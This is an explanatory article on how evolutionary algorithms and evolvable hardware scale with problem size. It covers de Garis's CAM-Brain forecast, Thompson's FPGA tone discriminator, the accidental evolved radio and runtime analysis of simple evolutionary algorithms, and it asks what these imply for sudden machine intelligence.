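# How evolutionary algorithms and evolved hardware scale with problem size, and what this implies for sudden machine intelligence

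## What are evolutionary algorithms and evolvable hardware, and how did they begin?

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modeled on biological evolution. It starts with candidate solutions to a problem, often random ones, makes altered copies, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats the process, perhaps many thousands of times. Engineers have used such algorithms to design antennas, schedule factories, write short programs and train neural networks. Evolvable hardware is the branch of the field that applies them to electronic circuits, often on chips whose wiring a computer can change.

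The method needs no theory of how a solution should work, only a way to tell better solutions from worse ones. This makes it attractive to people who want to build something that nobody understands well enough to design, such as a brain. In the 1990s a research group in Japan set out to evolve an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. If an evolutionary search could produce such a brain in a few months of machine time, human-level intelligence might arrive with little warning, and its makers would not know how it worked. Whether that is plausible depends largely on how much more searching a bigger problem takes.

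### One generation by hand

The genotype is the string of symbols that encodes a candidate solution, and the phenotype is the thing it encodes, such as a circuit. The fitness function gives each candidate a score. An evaluation is one scoring of one candidate, and the population is the current set of candidates. Gordon and Bentley's *On Evolvable Hardware* describes a loop in which the algorithm scores the population, picks parents with a bias towards high scores, recombines and mutates them, returns the offspring to the population, and repeats.

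In a simple example, each genotype is a string of eight bits, and its score is the number of ones. The best string is 11111111, but the algorithm is given only the scores of the strings it tries. Here is a random population of four.

| Name | Genotype | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11101000 | 4 |
| B | 00101101 | 4 |
| C | 01000010 | 2 |
| D | 10010001 | 3 |

A common way to select parents is a tournament, in which the algorithm draws two strings at random and the higher scorer breeds. Suppose the draws match A with C, B with D, A with D, and C with D. The winners are A, B, A and D, so C leaves no offspring.

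Crossover then cuts two parents at the same random point and swaps the bits after it. Cutting A and B after the fourth bit gives 11101101 and 00101000. Cutting A and D after the sixth gives 11101001 and 10010000. Finally, mutation flips each bit with a probability of one in eight, or one flip per string on average. In this example, it leaves the first child unchanged and flips one bit in each of the other three.

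| Parents | After crossover | After mutation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 11101101 | 11101101 | 6 |
| A and B | 00101000 | 00101010 | 3 |
| A and D | 11101001 | 11111001 | 6 |
| A and D | 10010000 | 00010000 | 1 |

After four new evaluations, the average score has risen from 3.25 to 4 and the best score from 4 to 6. Crossover created no new 1s. A and B had eight 1s between them, and so do their two children, but one child now has six of the eight, so selection can favor it. Mutation helped twice and hurt once. It will help less often now, because only two of the eight single flips improve a string with six 1s.

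*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, by Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, adopts a limit on mutation from the biochemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster. If a genotype has *l* bits and each flips with probability *m*, a copy has no mutations with probability (1 − *m*)^*l*, which is close to e^(−*ml*). If the best genotype produces σ times as many offspring as the average of the others, it keeps its place only while σe^(−*ml*) is at least 1, so *m* can be at most (ln σ)/*l*. The average number of flips per copy, *ml*, can therefore be at most ln σ, whatever the length of the genotype. This limit is about 0.7 for σ = 2 and about 3 for σ = 20. The result strictly holds only for an infinite population without crossover, and bits that do nothing loosen the limit in practice, but even a search over a million useful bits has to change only a few at a time.

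### Fitness landscapes

Biologists and computer scientists describe this as a fitness landscape, the pattern of scores over all possible candidates, where neighbours are one mutation apart. The eight-bit problem has 256 points with eight neighbours each. Its landscape is a single smooth hill, meaning that from any point below the top, at least one single-bit flip raises the score.

A small change to the scoring rule ruins this. If the score is instead the number of *zeros*, except that 11111111 scores 9, nearly every string has neighbours that lead it step by step towards 00000000, which scores 8 and differs from the best string in every position. A problem is called deceptive when small improvements lead away from the best solution, as they do here.

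Neutral mutations, which change the genotype but not the score, also matter because they let a population move across flat parts of the landscape. Thompson and colleagues give an example with two bits, where the score is 1 if both are ones and 0 otherwise. Going from 00 to 01 doesn't improve the score, but it puts 11 within reach of a single flip. They argue that in landscapes with many dimensions, long neutral paths like this run through much of the space, so a population gets stuck on a minor hill less often than a picture of ordinary hills would suggest. Only experiments can show how far this holds for a given problem.

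### Strings, numbers and programs

The example above was a genetic algorithm, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of strings and usually recombines them as well as mutating them. The standard form relies mainly on recombination, called crossover, and mutation is secondary. Toffoli (2000), in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, points out that only the fitness function has to interpret the strings. The same few lines of code can therefore be used to evolve timetables or aircraft wings.

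An evolution strategy works on real numbers, such as the angles of a wing or the connection weights of a neural network. It adds random noise to them and moves towards the variants that score well. The simplest version has one parent and one child, and the child replaces the parent if it scores at least as high.

Genetic programming evolves computer programs, usually in the form of trees. The expression *x* × (*x* + 1) is a tree with a multiplication at the root, *x* on one branch and an addition on the other. Crossover swaps branches between two trees, so offspring can be larger or smaller than their parents. Cartesian genetic programming (CGP) replaces the tree with a numbered list of nodes. Each node specifies its inputs and its operation, so "3, 5, AND" means an AND gate that combines the outputs of nodes 3 and 5. Nodes with no path to the output have no effect, so mutations in them are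 neutral, but a later mutation elsewhere can connect them.

### How a circuit becomes a genotype

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip that leaves the factory with no fixed function. It holds a grid of small logic cells with wires and switches between them. Configuration bits stored in memory determine what each cell computes and which wires connect, so loading new bits produces a new circuit on the same chip.

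In many FPGAs, each cell is a small look-up table. A cell with two inputs needs four bits, which give its output for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The setting 0001 is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Flipping the first bit gives 1001, a gate that outputs 1 only when its inputs are equal, so a single mutation can turn one working component into another. Other bits control the wiring, and flipping one of them connects or disconnects part of the circuit. Because the configuration is already a string of bits, a genetic algorithm can use it as a genotype almost unchanged.

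The fitness function then treats the circuit as a black box. It feeds in signals and compares the output with the desired one, regardless of how the circuit produces it. In extrinsic evolution, a computer simulates each candidate. In intrinsic evolution, as Thompson (1996) defines it in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, each evaluation measures the circuit's performance on a real chip. Simulation is convenient and avoids the quirks of a particular chip. But a simulation detailed enough to be faithful may take as long as the physical trial, as Thompson and colleagues warned, and simulating the fine physics of semiconductors may not be feasible at all. Either way, they considered the large number of trials the main drawback of the approach.

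### What scaling means

The effort of an evolutionary search is a product:

total effort = number of evaluations × cost of one evaluation

Each factor can grow with the size of the problem at its own rate. "Size" needs a definition each time, because it might mean bits in the genotype, inputs to a circuit, gates, or neurons. If the fitness function tests a logic circuit on every combination of inputs, it runs 256 tests for 8 inputs and about a million for 20. Each added input doubles the computation per evaluation, regardless of how many evaluations the search needs. By contrast, the computation needed to count the ones in a string grows only in proportion to the string's length.

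Growth is linear when it is proportional to the problem size *n*, polynomial when it is like *n*² or *n*³, and exponential when it is like 2^*n*. These differences seem unimportant on small problems.

| Size *n* | Linear: *n* | Polynomial: *n*² | Exponential: 2^*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | about 1 million |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | about 1 trillion |
| 80 | 80 | 6,400 | about 10^24 |

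At a million evaluations a second, the exponential search takes 13 days at size 40 and 38 billion years at size 80. A thousandfold speed-up lets a linear search handle a problem a thousand times larger and a quadratic search one about 32 times larger, but it adds only ten to the size an exponential search can handle.

The growth rates also multiply. If the number of evaluations rises as *n*² and the work per evaluation rises as *n*, total work rises as *n*³, so doubling the problem size means eight times the work. Any forecast of what evolution will build therefore has to account for both factors, but the most famous forecast in evolvable hardware, discussed below, dealt with only one.

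### From Turing to the programmable chip

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1948) treated intellectual activity as mainly search in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that was not published until 1968. Turing listed several kinds of search, including a "genetical or evolutionary search", which looks for a combination of genes and uses survival value as its criterion. The report did not include an algorithm or an experiment for this kind of search.

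In the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, then students at the Technical University of Berlin, developed the evolution strategy through experiments on physical objects. They put a hinged plate in a wind tunnel, changed the angles of its joints at random, and kept the changes that reduced drag. This would later be called intrinsic evolution, because they tested each shape in real airflow. In the United States, John Holland of the University of Michigan was working on a general theory of adaptation, and his 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* gave the genetic algorithm its standard form. In Toffoli's interpretation, Holland generalised the geneticist's textbook picture of chromosomes, crossover and mutation to artificial systems.

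The practice of evolving whole programs has several precursors. In an interview with Harm van den Dorpel, Julian Miller, the inventor of Cartesian genetic programming (CGP), mentioned one of them, Richard Forsyth's 1981 system BEAGLE, which predicted recovery from heart disease and British football results. John Koza's 1992 book *Genetic Programming* established the field, and the first international conference followed in 1996.

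In 1992 Hugo de Garis, an Australian who had moved from theoretical physics to artificial intelligence, realised after talking with electrical engineers that chips already on sale could serve as the hardware for an evolving machine. In *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1996), he explained that a genetic algorithm can use the instructions that configure a programmable chip as its chromosomes, rewriting the circuit for each one. He called the result a Darwin Machine and published the proposal in 1993. In the same year Tetsuya Higuchi and five co-authors, including de Garis, published *Evolving Hardware with Genetic Learning*. Thompson evolved a circuit directly on an FPGA in 1996. According to EPFL, the Swiss university, Miller and Peter Thomson developed a method for evolving digital circuits in 1997, which was named Cartesian genetic programming in 1999 and which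 they proposed as a general method in 2000.

Some of this work was useful quite early. Gordon and Bentley describe a chip that learned to control a prosthetic hand using signals from the user's arm muscles, and a genetic algorithm that corrected manufacturing errors in mobile phone filters, so that makers could use cheaper parts. Researchers at Japan's Electrotechnical Laboratory built an image compressor for high-precision printers that beat the international standard by around 50% on average. The compressor used a fixed formula to predict each dot of the image from some of the surrounding dots. A genetic algorithm chose which dots to use, and people designed everything else.

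### The billion-neuron brain

De Garis wanted to build an artificial brain, a much larger goal than tuning filters. As a doctoral student he had evolved small neural networks that made a simulated four-legged creature walk, turn, peck at food and mate, and nearly every network he tried to evolve had worked. He saw speed as the obstacle, because each added network slowed the simulation. In 1993 he joined the ATR laboratories near Kyoto and started the CAM-Brain project, which was meant to produce a brain of a billion neurons by 2001 to control a robot kitten with a thousand behaviours.

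The neurons were to be built in a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell updates its state from its own state and those of its neighbours. The genotype was a sequence of growth instructions such as "extend", "turn left" and "split". The instructions travelled along trails of cells, and whenever one reached the end of a trail, the trail grew accordingly. Where two trails collided, they could form a synapse. Once growth had finished, signals ran through the network, and the fitness function scored its output. MIT had built a special computer for cellular automata, the CAM-8, which updated 200 million cells a second.

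In his 1996 paper, de Garis worked out how long evolution would take. He expected to have the CAM2001, a machine 256 times as fast as the CAM-8, by the end of the project.

| Neurons | Machines | Evaluations | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 workstation | 1,000 | 4.6 days |
| 4 | 1 CAM-8 | 1,000 | 50 seconds |
| 40 | 10 CAM-8s | 1,000 | 8 minutes |
| 1,000 | 10 CAM-8s | 1,000 | 3.5 hours |
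| 1 million | 10 CAM-8s | 1,000 | 5 months |
| 1 million | 10 CAM2001s | 1,000 | 13.6 hours |
| 1 billion | 100 CAM2001s | 1,000 | 2 months |

The third column is the same in every row because De Garis assumed ten chromosomes and a hundred generations for every network, from four neurons to a billion. He correctly let the time per evaluation grow with the network, but he kept the number of evaluations fixed. Suppose the number of evaluations grew only in proportion to the number of neurons, which is about the mildest growth one could hope for. The billion-neuron network would then need 250 million times as many evaluations as the four-neuron one, and the two months in the last row would become roughly forty million years.

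De Garis based the assumption on what he called the "complexity independence" of evolutionary algorithms. He argued that the internal complexity of the evolving system is irrelevant so long as the score keeps rising. This is partly right, because the algorithm does not have to understand the network, and a tangled network is no harder to score than a tidy one. But he assumed that the score would keep rising, which is what he needed to show. A large system may offer fewer improvements, or improvements that are harder to hit by chance, and then the score stops rising or rises very slowly. De Garis's own trials gave some hint of this. A network with a constant output evolved perfectly, an oscillator took a full day on a workstation, and a simple retina that detected the motion of a line took longer still. He attributed this to slow computers. He also reported that doubling the space roughly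 doubled the number of synapses a network could grow, and took this as a good sign for larger brains. That result shows that big networks have room to grow, but not that a search can find one that does anything.

He described the times as lower bounds that excluded the time needed for human thinking and for evolving behaviours one after another. He did not expect to evolve a thousand behaviours at once, and he forecast superhuman machines for the late twenty-first century, not for 2001.

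In 1997 de Garis still expected to reach a billion neurons on time, according to *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, the abstract of a talk at George Mason University. By December 1998 the plan was for at most 40 million, though a billion was "still reachable if we really want". *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) sets out this plan and describes the FPGA-based computer that would carry it out. Evolving a single module of about a thousand neurons now took up to 60,000 evaluations, with a population of 30 to 100 over 200 to 600 generations, whereas the 1996 estimate had allowed 1,000 evaluations for the entire brain.

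Evolution would also no longer build the whole brain. People would specify what each of up to 32,000 modules should do, the machine would evolve the modules one at a time, and people would then connect them according to an architecture of their own. This is a sensible way round the scaling problem, because if every module stays the same size, the total number of evaluations rises only in proportion to the number of modules. But evolution then never works on anything larger than a module. The work of making the modules into a brain, by deciding what each should do and how they should fit together, goes back to the human designers whom the method was supposed to replace.

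Nobody found out whether they could have done it. De Garis moved in 2000 to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels, which had bought one of the machines for half a million dollars. In *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, a mailing list post, Broderick (2002) passed on de Garis's account of what followed. The machine overheated and cut the building's power. Starlab did not pay the supplier in full, and the supplier switched the machine off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month, and he wrote that it did evolve modules in a few seconds.

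So money problems and quarrels ended the project before its central idea was properly tested, and de Garis blamed them for its failure. The modules' reported results make its end less regrettable. Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*, not a strong source, says that they could, for instance, tell apart two square waves of different periods, or horizontal lines from random noise, but that the project never produced a working controller for the robot. De Garis tried again in China. *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Shi and colleagues, 2009) announced a four-year effort, with a budget of 10.5 million yuan, to evolve 10,000 to 50,000 modules and again have human "brain architects" connect them. He retired in late 2010, a year before it was due to end.

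### Doubts about the field

Toffoli, whose group at MIT had developed the cellular automata machines on which de Garis based his estimates, had meanwhile proposed an explanation for why genetic algorithms had played only a modest part in engineering. His example was a fitness function for evolving a camera. To produce a camera in reasonable time, the function must recognise the intermediate stages and reward them in a suitable order. It must also not reward things that look like a camera but take no pictures. And writing it should require much less knowledge than designing a camera, or there is no point. Toffoli thought that ambitious projects tended to fail on this last condition. They may produce a good design, but only because the engineer has put a great deal of knowledge about the design into the fitness function. Faster chips would not help much with this. Natural evolution avoids the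 problem because it has no goal set in advance. Toffoli was content with genetic algorithms for open-ended exploration and for local tuning, and the phone filters and the printer fit that view well.

Around 2010, researchers in evolvable hardware concluded that the circuits they could evolve were about as large and complex as those of fifteen years earlier, and seldom competed with conventional designs. Many named scalability as their hardest problem, and some doubted that there was a way forward. In *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?*, written for the electronics magazine *EETimes*, Clarke (2012) recalled the excitement of reading in the mid-1990s about Thompson's work at the University of Sussex, where a circuit had evolved on an ordinary Xilinx FPGA.

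## What did the first circuit evolved on an FPGA show?

The Sussex circuit that Clarke remembered distinguished a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Thompson wanted the output to go to 5 volts as soon as one tone arrived and to 0 volts for the other. This is trivial for a circuit with a clock, or with a resistor and capacitor to time the input, but he provided neither. The cells he used pass on a signal in a few nanoseconds, and one cycle of the input lasted around a hundred thousand times as long. He reports that many people thought the task was impossible under these conditions.

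### The set-up

Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, an FPGA with a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could receive signals from its four neighbours, combine two or three of them with a logic function, and send out on each side either the result or a neighbour's signal. Eighteen bits configured each cell, so the genotype had 1,800 bits and there were about 10^542 possible circuits. None of them could damage the chip, so the algorithm could load any string without checking it first.

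The search was an ordinary genetic algorithm that started from 50 random strings. Each generation consisted of an unchanged copy of the previous best string and 49 offspring, and the top-ranked string had on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. Crossover had a probability of 0.7, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. Thompson based this mutation rate on a theory by his colleague Inman Harvey, "along with a little experimentation". The rate is well above Eigen and Schuster's limit of about 0.7 flips for a twofold advantage, but only 32 of the 100 cells mattered in the finished circuit, and their share of the 2.7 flips is less than 0.9. Copying the best string unchanged also protected it from mutation.

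To score a circuit, Thompson's equipment loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was:

fitness = (1/10) × | *k*₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

Here *k*₁ is 1/30,730.746 and *k*₂ is 1/30,527.973. The score rises with the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. Because the formula takes an absolute value, it does not matter which tone gets the higher voltage.

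The two constants differ by less than one per cent, but the search depended on that difference. A circuit that only connects the input to the output gives slightly different integrator readings for the two tones. With equal constants, this useless circuit earned a small score and became a local peak from which the population could not escape. Thompson therefore adjusted the constants until a plain connection scored zero.

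His earlier attempts had failed because the fitness function was too coarse. It registered only whether the output was above or below the voltage at which a logic gate switches. Suppose a circuit's output averages 4.9 volts for one tone and 4.8 for the other. The circuit has begun to distinguish the tones, but both outputs count as high in a threshold test, so its score doesn't improve. If nearly all the early circuits tie in this way, selection can't favor the better ones. Averaging the voltage allowed small improvements like this to raise a circuit's fitness.

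Evolution can succeed even when the fitness function uses a threshold. *Evolution in Materio* describes a search for a device that could distinguish 100 Hz from 5 kHz, using a physical material instead of an FPGA. The fitness function measured the percentage of output samples on the correct side of 0.1 volts, so a device that was right some of the time got partial credit. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working discriminator.

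### Five thousand generations

Thompson kept an oscilloscope attached to the output throughout the run, and recorded how the best circuit behaved.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts whatever the input, with a score due only to noise |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high half of the wave |
| 650 | Mostly high at 1 kHz, still a copy of the input at 10 kHz |
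| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, still a copy at 10 kHz |
| 1,400 | Mostly high at 1 kHz and mostly low at 10 kHz, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low at 1 kHz, high at 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, without spikes |

The search took an indirect route. By generation 1,400 the clean response to the 1 kHz tone had disappeared, and the best circuit instead responded partly correctly to both tones. Later the output changed polarity, which the formula did not penalize because it took an absolute value. Thompson ran the search for about another thousand generations after the last spikes disappeared and saw no further change.

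Thompson writes that some of the waveforms along the way "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output normally goes fully high or fully low. Designers keep it in those two states by following rules, especially about when a signal may feed back to its own source. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the gates could behave as analogue components.

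The 50 strings had also become closely related before the scores began to climb. Most of the run therefore consisted of small changes to a single family of circuits, and the variety of the random starting population contributed little.

Fifty circuits over 5,000 generations make 250,000 evaluations. Each evaluation required playing five seconds of tones, so together they took 14.5 days. Thompson gives the total as two to three weeks, which includes the time for saving data. Breeding the strings and loading them onto the chip took almost no time, so a faster computer would hardly have helped. He did not know whether shorter bursts would have worked. If the measurement is too brief, noise hides the small improvements that the search has to detect.

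### Thirty-two cells

Thompson then tried to find out which parts the circuit needed to function. He first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output and removed everything else, which left about half of the circuit.

Next Thompson wrote a program that repeatedly picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell fixed. Some cells in one corner had individual effects too small for the program to measure, but fixing all of them noticeably worsened the circuit's performance, so he checked these by watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time. In the end he could fix 68 cells without changing the circuit's behaviour. The remaining 32 included several with no wired path to the output.

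Most of these disconnected cells mattered only slightly. Holding one of them constant produced stray pulses or delayed the response to a change of tone. But holding one particular cell constant degraded the circuit severely, even though the output of its logic function was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that the cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

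Popular accounts are more dramatic. Damn Interesting's *on the origin of circuits* (2007) says the circuit had 37 working cells and five disconnected ones, and that it lost its ability to discriminate when Thompson disabled any one of the five. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, gives electromagnetic coupling as the explanation and omits the alternatives.

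Nobody has fully explained how the circuit works. Thompson and a colleague later found that it made its decision within 200 nanoseconds of the end of each high pulse, based on how long the pulse had lasted. But every signal they could observe was static during the pulse, so something on the chip kept track of time without circuit activity in the usual sense. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the effect. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell give one possible cause, parasitic capacitance, which is the slight, unintended ability of wires and transistors to store charge. The disconnected cells seem to have a lesser role. They lie on or beside the paths of timing-critical signals and fine-tune the delays.

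### Did it work anywhere else?

A circuit that depends on such effects might work only on the piece of silicon where it evolved. To test this, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best individual lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another came within 0.1 per cent of perfect there. After 100 more generations, which took 5,000 evaluations and about seven hours, the search had restored perfect performance. Reaching it from random strings had taken 4,100 generations. When he moved the repaired population back to the original region, the best individual again did worse, but another worked perfectly.

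He also tested the circuit at different temperatures. During the run the chip's case had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. He heated it to 43°C with a 60-watt bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At each extreme the output for one of the tones was wrong for a small fraction of the time, because the dividing line between low and high frequencies had moved. At the normal temperature the output was steady at 0 volts below 1.6 kHz and at 5 volts above 4.5 kHz, which left a comfortable margin on both sides, but heat or cold gradually reduced it.

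None of these results is the total failure for which the circuit became famous. In *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, in *Discover* magazine, Taubes wrote of Thompson's circuits in general that they would not work after a temperature change of a few degrees, or on another chip of the same type. Damn Interesting made the weaker claim that the circuit "did not work reliably" on other chips. Layzell, who was also at Sussex, made the stronger claim in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998). He wrote that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or on another area of the same one, though a fairly small number of further generations repaired it. The measured loss on another area of the same chip was 7 per cent, so by "failed" he presumably meant that the circuit no longer worked perfectly. Thompson later tried a different chip, and the circuit performed worse there too, which is a real weakness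 in an engineering product but not a total failure.

Other evolved circuits have failed completely. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiments, and other manufacturers kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret, which stopped this kind of research for about two decades. After hobbyists worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern FPGA, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on one and copied it to three others. On two of them it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency. When they heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the output dropped to zero until the chip cooled. The legend may fit this oscillator best, but it was a poor one even on its own chip, where its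 frequency wandered by up to 100 Hz.

The same researchers also designed a simple oscillator by hand and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent. Conventional digital design tolerates differences like this because a clock sets when every part reads its inputs. Circuits that use the delays themselves to keep time lack this protection. Researchers at Bell Labs had already met the problem. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports that the frequencies of their evolved circuits depended on the temperature and on the particular piece of silicon.

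### Several chips at once

To remedy this, Thompson made robustness part of the score. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and to reward the circuits that worked on all of them. By the time Taubes visited, he was using five chips from different factories, a few of them equivalent to factory seconds. Whitley and his co-authors describe the apparatus, which Thompson called the Evolvatron. He presented this work in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) and continued it with Layzell in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000).

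Because the chips run side by side, an evaluation takes no longer than before, but it needs several times the hardware. Layzell thought this was the only practical method, because each test lasts only seconds and heating and cooling a single chip in that time would be far too slow. He was less sure that it was desirable, because a circuit that has to work on every chip cannot use the peculiarities of any one of them. The first circuit needed remarkably few components partly because it used such physical effects.

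The differences between chips also make it harder to speed up the search. Fifty chips could score the whole population at once and get through the 250,000 evaluations faster, but a string might then score highest only because it was loaded onto a favourable chip. Whitley and colleagues name this as an obstacle in their own work, where loading each circuit took about 3.5 seconds.

### The evolved radio

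The best-known case of a circuit using something its makers had not thought of came from an attempt to evolve oscillators. Layzell had built a test board called the evolvable motherboard, on which about 1,500 electronic switches could connect plug-in components in almost any arrangement. This experiment used ten transistors, and the aim was to produce a steady 25 kHz signal without capacitors.

A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a fitness function that rewarded only oscillation gave the search almost nothing to select. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was noise. Circuits with an output frequency above 60 Hz scored higher the closer that frequency was to 25 kHz and the steadier it stayed over twenty samples taken across two milliseconds. He chose the 60 Hz cut-off to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

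Ten of the twenty runs produced a real oscillator within 1 per cent of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some circuits that scored well did not oscillate stably. They appeared to be amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and these signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to pass for an oscillation. The tracks of the printed circuit board acted as an aerial and led to an open switch, whose extremely high resistance made the circuit so sensitive that its output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand near it.

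The story spread through posts such as Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002), in which Bird guesses that one sudden key mutation let the circuit pick up the signals. "Invented the radio" overstates the result. The search was meant to evolve an oscillator, and it produced a receiver because the fitness function did not distinguish between the two. Layzell had blocked one kind of interference but missed another. The Bell Labs oscillators passed their fitness test in a similar way, by running at a different frequency that the measuring equipment recorded as the target.

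The true oscillators also depended on their surroundings and their particular components. Bird and Layzell report that some of them stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because part of the current flowed through it to ground.

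Bird and Layzell saw an advantage in this. They argued that a simulated circuit could never have become a radio, because a simulation contains only the influences its programmer puts in, and nobody would have included the nearby computers. They knew of only one earlier device that had formed a new sense in this way, which the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask built in 1958. Pask passed current through a metal-salt solution in which iron threads grew and dissolved, and rewarded useful growth with more current. In about half a day, the threads could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

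If they are right, the speed of such a search is limited, because it depends on unmodelled physics and each candidate has to be built and measured in real time. A simulation, by contrast, can run on faster computers every year.

### One point on the curve

Thompson's experiment was one run on one task at one size, so it can't show how effort grows with problem size. By 1998, according to Layzell, the longest genotype that had led to a useful physical circuit was 3,500 bits, while a circuit covering the whole XC6216 would need roughly 200,000 bits, 111 times the length of Thompson's. At five seconds per evaluation, the search would take a little over four years if the number of evaluations rose in proportion to genotype length, and nearly five hundred years if it rose with the square of the length. The 1996 results give no reason to prefer either estimate, and they don't rule out a much longer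 search.

The run shows that a search can reach a working circuit after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities, provided that small improvements lead there. The circuit used only a fortieth of the chip, and Thompson told Taubes that a human designer would have needed 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, or a clock. This small size does not necessarily mean that the method has great power in reserve, because a small circuit can still take a long search to find. The smallness may also be partly a by-product of the method. Thompson points out that searches like his tend to drift towards genotypes that most mutations don't harm, which can happen when fewer cells affect the circuit's behaviour.

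The circuit's structure is another reason for caution. Human designers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another, so that they can change one without upsetting the rest. Thompson deliberately left out those restrictions, and the result was a tangle of feedback loops in which even unconnected neighbouring cells interfere with one another. With 32 cells, enough mutations were still improvements for evolution to succeed. With thousands of cells, a change that helps in one place could do damage in many more places, though the experiment did not test this.

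Later experiments have produced a few more small circuits. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, another team evolved a tone discriminator on a current chip, so the original success was not peculiar to one XC6216. Thompson later evolved a circuit that distinguished the spoken words "stop" and "go". According to Damn Interesting, this took only a few hundred more generations. If so, starting from a working design again saved most of the effort, as it did in the move across the chip, but the article is unreliable on other details of the experiment.

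Layzell expected the major difficulty in using the whole chip to be writing a fitness function, rather than the length of the genotype, because a problem that needed so many cells would be complex. Even telling two tones apart had required a correction of less than one per cent after one scoring rule failed.

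## How does the number of trials grow with problem size?

Measuring how the search effort grows on Thompson's chip would take decades, because each evaluation takes five seconds. Mathematicians instead invent scoring rules simple enough to analyse exactly, and calculate how many evaluations an evolutionary algorithm needs, on average, before it first tries the best solution. They call this runtime analysis, although it counts evaluations, not seconds. In *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, Lehre and Oliveto (2017) date the approach to the early 1990s. Earlier theories, including Holland's, had tried to describe how the search behaves without estimating how long it takes.

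Many of the results concern one of the simplest evolutionary algorithms, the (1+1) EA. It starts with a random string of *n* bits, the parent, and makes one child by copying the parent and flipping each bit with probability 1/*n*. If the child scores at least as high, it replaces the parent, and the process repeats. A child has one flipped bit on average. About 37 per cent of children have exactly one, 37 per cent have none, and 18 per cent have two. Any string can turn into any other in a single step, so the algorithm always finds the best string eventually, though it may take an extremely long time.

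### Counting ones

The standard first problem is OneMax, used in the eight-bit example, where the score is the number of ones. The fitness-level method sorts all strings into levels by score and estimates how long the parent stays on each level. Suppose the parent has *z* zeros left.

1. A mutation flips one particular zero with probability 1/*n*. It leaves the other *n* − 1 bits alone with probability (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which is never below 1/e, or about 0.37.
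2. Any of the *z* zeros will do, so the child is better than the parent with probability at least *z*/(e*n*).
3. An event with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the parent waits at most e*n*/*z* evaluations for an improvement.
4. The parent never gets worse, so it leaves each level at most once. Adding up the waits for every *z* from *n* down to 1 gives the total:

e*n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ≤ e*n* × (ln *n* + 1)

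With 100 bits, the wait is at most about 5 evaluations when fifty zeros remain, 27 when ten remain, and 272 when one remains. The last bit alone takes about a quarter of the run, because nearly every mutation hits bits that are already right. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) derives the same growth rate with a different argument. Each evaluation removes, on average, at least a fraction 1/(e*n*) of the remaining wrong bits, so their number decays roughly exponentially and the last few take the longest to fix.

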